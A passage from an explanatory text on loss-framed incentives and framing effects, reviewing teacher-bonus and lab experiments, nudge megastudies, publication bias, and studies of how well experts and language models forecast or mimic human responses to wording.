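| Second year | No effect | No effect |
| Both years | 0.051 | 0.124 |

The 0.124 compares teachers on the loss contract with teachers who had no bonus, so it includes the effects of both the money and the frame. The effect of the frame alone is the gap between the columns, about 0.07 over the two years. In the first year, the gap was 0.13, just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.051).

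*Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Loss Aversion*, the 2012 working paper from this project, reported a much larger effect of the loss contract, between 0.201 and 0.398. Fryer and colleagues note that teachers and students moved between groups in the second year, which may have hidden an effect, but they accept that the first-year result may not replicate. They also found signs that teachers who had been on the loss contract in the first year remained more effective over the next five years, though that estimate was not significant on its own.

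The experiment does show that a school district can run a scheme like this. The teachers' union agreed to it, about 90% of teachers joined, and participation rose in the second year.

### Twenty-six experiments together

Ferraro and Tracy searched for every experiment that randomly assigned equivalent gain and loss contracts and measured performance. They found 26, including the Kentucky and McEvoy grading experiments and the experiments on pupils' rewards and teachers' bonuses. In 21 of them, people did better under the loss contract. The averages below are differences between the two contracts, in standard deviations.

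| Experiments | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Laboratory-style tasks in the field | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| Field | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| All 26 | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| Laboratory, corrected for missing studies | 0.02 | −0.19 to 0.23 |
| All 26, corrected for missing studies | 0.00 | −0.14 to 0.14 |

The field average is small and precisely estimated. It covers factories, schools and car dealerships, where researchers tracked performance for periods ranging from part of an hour to a school year. An employer who relied on the laboratory average would expect roughly 16 times the benefit found in field experiments.

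Ferraro and Tracy then ran their own laboratory experiment with 268 students at Georgia State University. The students counted the ones in grids of zeros and ones for 25 cents a grid, up to 100 grids. Each student worked one four-minute round under each contract, in random order. For the loss round, they received $25 in cash beforehand and paid back 25 cents for every grid short of 100. They could take 20-second breaks for 30 cents each, so that they had an alternative to working, as people do in most jobs.

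Students completed 29.3 grids on average under the gain contract and 30.2, or 3% more, under the loss contract. The difference was significant, but at 0.12 standard deviations it was about a third of the average effect in earlier laboratory experiments.

The high target may have reduced the effect. No student completed more than 50 grids, so everyone had to return at least half of the cash, and Ferraro and Tracy cite work suggesting that loss contracts fail when the target is out of reach. But if loss aversion were strong, the target should not have mattered much. According to the 1992 parameters, a student at 30 grids would value the next 25 cents about twice as much under the loss contract.

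### Why laboratories find larger effects

Publication bias and small samples probably explain much of the gap. The median laboratory experiment had 114 participants. If the true effect were 0.12, only about one in ten experiments of that size would find a significant advantage for the loss contract, and each of those would overstate the effect at least threefold.

Two of the laboratory experiments show how easy it is to miss disappointing results. One was part of a British government report. The other appeared in an article about cheating, which found that people cheat more to avoid a loss. The article's title and abstract did not mention that loss framing failed to raise productivity, and Ferraro and Tracy missed it in an earlier version of their analysis. Without these two experiments, the laboratory average would be 0.52 instead of 0.33.

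The correction to 0.02 is less reliable than the evidence of bias. The trim-and-fill method assumes that small studies scatter evenly around the true average. When small studies with large positive effects have no counterparts on the other side, it adds imaginary ones to balance them. The corrected estimate could plausibly be as high as 0.23, so its close match with the field average is partly luck. The estimate is compatible with the 0.12 from the new experiment and does not show that the laboratory effect is zero.

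Task length is a weaker explanation. Most laboratory tasks lasted less than two hours, while several field experiments lasted months, so an initial burst of effort could have worn off in the field. But Ferraro and Tracy's rounds lasted only four minutes and still produced a small effect. Testing whether the effect fades would require following the same workers under both contracts from the first hour into later months, which no experiment in their analysis did.

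Another possibility is that people work harder to keep money they already hold. Experiments that paid the reward in advance had an average effect of 0.24, compared with 0.08 for those that changed only the wording, but that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.20). Holding cash also does not guarantee a large effect, since the Georgia students held $25 and the Chicago pupils $20. An employer who wants to avoid reclaiming wages could change only the wording, but the more relevant average across laboratory and field experiments is then 0.08, and its interval includes zero.

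Any effect that remains may have little to do with loss aversion. Like the 40 points in the Austrian game, a starting sum of $25 for 100 grids may indicate what performance is expected, and some workers may aim higher because of it.

### Which contract workers choose

After trying both contracts, the Georgia students chose one for a third round. The gain contract was chosen by 66% and the loss contract by 22%, while 13% had no preference. The loss contract raised productivity only among the students who chose it. They completed about 3.5 more grids under it than under the gain contract, while everyone else completed about 0.2 more, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The students who chose the loss contract had been slower than the others under the gain contract, and the loss contract only brought them up to the same level.

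These students seem to know that they need a push, but they chose their contract after seeing their results. A student who happened to do badly in the gain round and well in the loss round had a reason to pick the loss contract, so sorting students by that choice would produce the same pattern by chance. Asking for preferences before the first round, or measuring the effect again in later rounds, would separate the two explanations.

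Other experiments have given conflicting results about which contract workers prefer. Imas, Sadoff and Samek (2016) found that people would pay an average of $2.54 to work for a T-shirt under a loss contract and $1.76 under a gain contract. They suggested that people use the loss contract to commit themselves to working hard. Ferraro and Tracy reply that an average can differ from the majority's preference. If seven people in ten would pay $1 extra for the gain contract and three would pay $5 extra for the loss contract, people would pay more on average for the loss contract even though most prefer the gain contract.

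In an experiment by de Quidt (2018) with 687 online workers, the acceptance rate for a job was 11 percentage points higher when its pay was framed as a loss. Those workers had probably never worked under such a contract, and some may have accepted out of curiosity. Experience shifted preferences in different directions in two other studies. In an early laboratory study by Luft, the preference for gain contracts grew with experience. In a field experiment by Brownback and Sadoff, college instructors preferred gain contracts but came to like loss contracts more after using them.

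Even a mild dislike of loss contracts could cancel their benefit to an employer. If a loss contract raises output by 3% but makes recruitment harder, the firm may have to offer higher pay to fill its vacancies. A study of factory workers whose contracts included both bonuses and penalties found that they were more likely to quit after a penalty. Letting workers choose whether to take a loss contract would avoid this, but the firm would have to run two pay systems.

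### Whether the Budapest result changes the picture

Ferraro and Tracy published their analysis four years before the Budapest experiment appeared. That experiment's 7.9-point difference on the final exam is about 0.31 standard deviations, close to the laboratory average and far above the field average. But it is much less precise than the field experiments combined, so including it in a precision-weighted average would raise the field estimate only from 0.02 to about 0.03.

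The result changes little for pay, because students on a compulsory course cannot leave for a competitor with grading they prefer, and nobody has to reclaim cash from them.

Three studies now report higher marks under loss framing, and the change costs almost nothing, so there is more reason to take it seriously for grades. The main weakness of the Kentucky, Midwestern and Budapest experiments is that they assigned whole classes to a grading system. A university could avoid this by randomizing individual students within each class, so that the online gradebook counts up for some and down for others. It could also have the work marked by people who don't know which group each student is in.

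## How well the effect of a wording can be forecast

Someone choosing a wording may want to know whether it will help or hurt, how much difference it will make, or which of several candidates will do best. A forecaster can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Suppose three new reminders raise attendance at a clinic by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 percentage points, and two people had forecast the results:

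| | Reminder A | Reminder B | Reminder C | Average error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | – | – |
| First forecast | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 4.9 points | Correct |
| Second forecast | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 points | Reversed |

Both forecasts are right about the direction of the effect. A clinic that followed the first would send the best reminder but expect five times the real benefit, while one that followed the second would budget accurately but send the worst reminder.

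A forecast is useful only if it beats a simple rule. A forecast of direction might be compared with a coin toss, and a forecast of size with an assumption of no effect or with the average effect of similar past messages. If a forecaster ranks several wordings, the top choice should do better on average than one picked at random. With only two wordings, ranking them is the same as predicting the direction of the difference.

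### Expert forecasts of effort

For *What Motivates Effort?* (2017), DellaVigna and Pope paid 9,861 online workers $1 each to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. The 18 versions of the instructions differed in essentially one paragraph. Some offered extra pay for a higher score, while others offered a donation to charity or compared the worker with other people. The researchers gave 208 academics the results for three rates of pay and asked them to forecast the other 15 results, which nobody had yet seen.

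Two of the versions offered the same reward in different frames. According to Mapping Ignorance's *What motivates effort?* (2018), workers either gained 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points or lost 40 cents for falling short. Effort rose by about 40% under both frames. It rose slightly more under the loss frame, but the difference was not significant.

The experts expected the loss frame to work about as well as a gain twice as large, as a λ of about 2 would suggest, and the result roughly matched their forecast. This is weak support for loss aversion, however, because workers responded so little to extra money. Raising the pay from 1 cent to 10 cents per 100 points increased effort by only 7%, so doubling a bonus was unlikely to add much, and effort would be nearly the same whether λ was 1 or 2.

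DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017) reports that the experts' average forecasts for all 15 versions had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. The average was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, because individual errors partly cancel out. Averaging just five experts gave much of this benefit. Professors with more citations, or with research on the topic, did no better than their colleagues.

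Students and online workers misjudged the overall level of effort more than the academics did, but individually they ranked the versions just as well, with a typical rank correlation of about 0.4. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the rank correlation was 0.83 for the academics and 0.95 for the online workers.

Those figures may be too optimistic for someone comparing two similar sentences. Some of the 15 versions offered money and others only encouragement, and it is fairly easy to guess that money works better. But the experts' average forecast also correctly ranked the six versions without personal pay. The forecasters also knew three results from the same task, while a writer with a new message usually has no such results.

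DellaVigna and Pope also tried to predict their results by averaging findings from 42 earlier papers. These predictions had more than twice the average error of forecasts by the experts, who had read a description of the task.

Other evidence suggests that experts usually overestimate effects. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. More confident forecasters were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists predicted behaviour no better than simple heuristics and models, and often worse, partly because they overestimated how well interventions work.

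These findings are compatible, because forecasts can overstate effects and still rank them correctly. If past forecasts have been about twice the true size, halving the next ones should make them more accurate without changing the ranking.

### Picking the best of many messages

A megastudy tests many interventions at once on the same population and outcome, so forecasters' rankings of those interventions can be checked directly against its results. *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman et al., 2022) tested 22 sets of text messages about flu vaccination on 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients. The texts raised the vaccination rate by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The most effective version was two texts, sent three days apart, saying that a vaccine was "waiting for you".

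Neither experts nor laypeople predicted that this version would win. The result is easy to explain afterwards with loss aversion, since patients may feel that a vaccine set aside for them is already theirs. But a campaigner who knew the theory could have made a similar case for several of the other messages.

Picking the best of 22 messages is a demanding test. A random choice succeeds less than 5% of the time, and a forecaster could get most of the order right and still miss the winner. The message that came top may also not be the most effective one. With equal groups of about 30,000 people, the difference between two messages would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. If all 22 had been equally effective, the top one would still have looked about half a percentage point better than average by chance.

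A 2021 megastudy by Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes for encouraging 61,293 gym members to exercise. Weekly visits rose significantly under 45% of the programmes, but here too independent judges failed to predict which would work best. In the South African loan letter experiment, the researchers had only modest success at predicting which features would attract borrowers. When candidate wordings are similar, testing several is safer than relying on anyone's prediction of which will work best.

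### From journals to government letters

Published averages are also a poor guide to what happens at scale. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials of nudges in academic journals with 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States. These units use behavioural science to improve public services, mostly through inexpensive changes to letters, emails and other communications.

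| | Average increase in take-up | Relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that publication bias, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap. In a trial with 500 people per group, where 25% of the control group take up a service, a true effect of 1.4 points would be statistically significant only if chance made it look almost four times as large. Differences in the nudges themselves explained most of the remaining gap. The gap between laboratory and field experiments on loss-framed pay was even larger.

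A similar dispute followed *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies that found an average effect size of d = 0.43. The studies covered many techniques besides wording, such as changing the default option, and effects were smaller for techniques that changed only how information was presented. Mertens and colleagues found signs of publication bias and calculated that, if the bias was severe, the true average could be as low as 0.08.

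In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier and colleagues (2022) averaged over many statistical models, some assuming publication bias and some not, and gave more weight to those that fitted the data better. The corrected average effect was 0.04, with a range from 0.00 to 0.14.

The title overstates the result. The studies varied a great deal, and an average near zero can include some nudges that work well and others that do nothing. Corrections for publication bias are also unreliable when true effects vary, as in the meta-analysis of risky-choice framing, where the correction raised the average. But the government trials provide a check without such a correction, because DellaVigna and Linos included the unpublished ones. The 1.4-point increase they found, from a starting rate of about 17%, is equivalent to a d of about 0.04.

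The exact match is partly luck, since the two datasets cover different interventions. But it supports an initial forecast that rewording a government letter will have an effect of one or two percentage points, rather than eight or nine. An effect of that size may still be worthwhile because rewording a letter costs little.

### Models learned from thousands of choices

Another way to improve forecasts is to replace prospect theory's formulas with ones learned from data. Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks, which are flexible models that learn patterns from examples, to predict the share of people who would choose each gamble. They began with tight restrictions and loosened them in steps:

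1. The model could learn any utility function but had to use the stated probabilities, as in expected utility.
2. It could also learn any weighting function, as in prospect theory.
3. It could value a gamble in any way that depended only on that gamble's amounts and probabilities.
4. It could also let the value of a gamble depend on the alternative.

People apparently don't value each gamble separately, as prospect theory assumes they do, because the models that dropped this assumption predicted best. Peterson and colleagues also found that a simpler model, which switches between two value functions and two weighting functions depending on the problem, did almost as well. But the flexible models needed a lot of data, and the older theories predicted better when there were few problems to learn from.

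The learned models predict how many people will choose each option, which prospect theory has no rule for. But a model whose only inputs are amounts and probabilities cannot predict a framing effect, because two descriptions of the same gamble have identical inputs. To predict one, a researcher must first decide which outcomes readers will see as gains and which as losses.

The models may also learn the habits of one group of participants. Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared the online data with laboratory data. Even when one gamble was plainly better, the online participants' choices were closer to 50–50, probably because they chose less carefully. A forecast for attentive customers could therefore be wrong even if the model fits the data it was trained on well.

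Language models can take the wording itself as input. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model further trained on text records of 160 psychology experiments, in which over 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In the paper's tests, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when the story around a task was changed.

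Later tests have been less favourable. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in some tasks with a request to choose option A, Centaur often still gave the answers that were correct in the original task. This is a serious weakness for forecasting the effect of wording, because the model may respond to familiar cues rather than to the changed wording.

Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that the model Centaur predicted people's choices well but behaved differently from people when it had to generate a whole series of choices itself. Prediction is easier because the model is given the person's earlier choices, which someone testing a new message doesn't have.

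Training on a wider range of experiments may help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for new studies were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers than the same model's predictions before this training. But a model could get better at matching that distribution without getting better at predicting the difference between two wordings.

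### Language models as stand-in participants

Researchers can also run an experiment on a language model in place of a group of people, giving it each version of the text many times and comparing the answers. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12 well-known studies, including the ten problems in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 article. It tested ten models, each with four kinds of instructions. Some gave the model no identity, while others described a participant's age, education or life story.

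One score measures whether the models' answers and people's answers support the same conclusion about an effect. It runs from 0 to 1, and an effect in the wrong direction scores close to 0. The best combination of model and instructions averaged 0.53 across the 12 studies. On the four studies of individual judgment, which include the 1981 problems, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.67. The published averages combine framing with three other topics, so they do not show how well the models did on the disease problem.

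A second score measures whether the effects are the right size. The best result was 0.27, compared with about 0.93 for an ideal replication of the human studies with the same sample sizes. The main weakness was in ranking the effects by size. Effects that were large in people were often not large in the models, and the correlation between human and model effect sizes was never above 0.31. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, so the strongest models available in late 2026 might do better.

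Memorization does not explain these results well, since it should have raised the scores. When Liu and colleagues reworded two of the other studies, one on moral judgment and one on trust, the scores fell by no more than about 5 percentage points. They also found that recognising a study did not guarantee reproducing its result. They did not run these checks on the framing problems.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested framing more directly. They wrote four scenarios, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and gave each to six models in both gain and loss frames. All six models chose the safe option more often in the gain frame, as people usually do. The difference ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points and was above 40 for five of the models, compared with the 20 to 30 points typical of people.

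The researchers also surveyed 198 students, who could open up to four cards with more information before choosing. Across all 792 decisions, students chose the safe option 67% of the time in the gain scenarios and 56% in the loss scenarios, a difference of 11 percentage points. When students opened no more than one card, the difference was 19 points. But the students saw the outbreak and the fund only as gains, and the storm and the wildfire only as losses, so their figures mix the effects of topic and wording. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore do not compare the sizes directly.

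The models' results also depended on details that should matter little. Paraphrasing the scenarios without changing the frame changed a model's framing effect by 7 to 50 points. With information cards, two of the OpenAI models showed almost no framing effect except in the outbreak scenario, where "400 people will die" closely resembles the 1981 wording. Those models may have learned a response to the famous problem or may react to any mention of deaths.

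*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. On the original framing problem, Jev chose the sure option 100% of the time in the gain frame and 97% in the loss frame, a far smaller drop than among the students in 1981. The probability it gave the gamble was about 34 points higher in the loss frame, the same direction as in people. On an edited problem, that probability was about 11 points lower in the loss frame. Jev's makers did not design it to imitate people, and the researchers did not give the edited problem to human participants. Still, a forecast of Jev's probabilities based only on the original problem would have had the wrong direction for the edited one.

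Describing a participant to the model does not reliably solve the problem. In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) told four models to answer as a shopkeeper or an economist. The models responded differently to the same description, and only one showed the smaller framing effect the researchers expected from an economist. Their question differed from the standard disease problem because it compared saving 200 people with letting 400 die and included no gamble. The expectation about economists is also doubtful, since Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) found about the same framing effect among certified public accountants as among students.

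In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on new gambles instead of the famous problems. Models trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff, whatever the frame. Conversational models were more sensitive to framing than people were. No leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with the human choices.

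On framing, Ge and colleagues count a chooser as consistent if it switches options when gains become losses. This suits mirror-image gambles, where someone who maximises the expected payoff should switch. But people who take a sure gain and gamble to avoid a sure loss also switch, so the measure can count prospect theory's usual pattern as consistency. It therefore does not show that people would ignore a change in wording.

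These experiments give little reason to treat a model's choices as an estimate of how people will respond. Conversational models often get the direction of a framing effect right but exaggerate its size. Models that reason well may show no effect, because they work out that the options are equivalent.

### Asking a model for a forecast

A model that is a poor substitute for a participant may still forecast an experiment's results well. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans for economics experiments and asked them to predict the results. The models could not search the internet, and the results came out after their training data ended, which makes memorization unlikely. The full set contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

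The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 of the papers. Its average squared error was about 47% lower than that from assuming no effect, and about 39% lower than that from using the average result of the other papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result. The forecasts were only slightly too extreme. When a forecast was 0.10 higher, the result tended to be about 0.086 higher.

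Most of the models' uncertainty estimates were also reasonably accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a campaigner could use the width of the ranges to decide which messages most need a trial.

The experiments covered many kinds of intervention, and Vivalt does not report separate results for changes of wording. The experiments also had unusually detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be better when the plan was longer, so forecasts based on a one-line description of two email subject lines may be worse.

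For a choice that divides people about equally, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 percentage points. A forecast with that error can distinguish a framing effect of 25 points from no effect, but the error is larger than the average benefit in the nudge units' trials.
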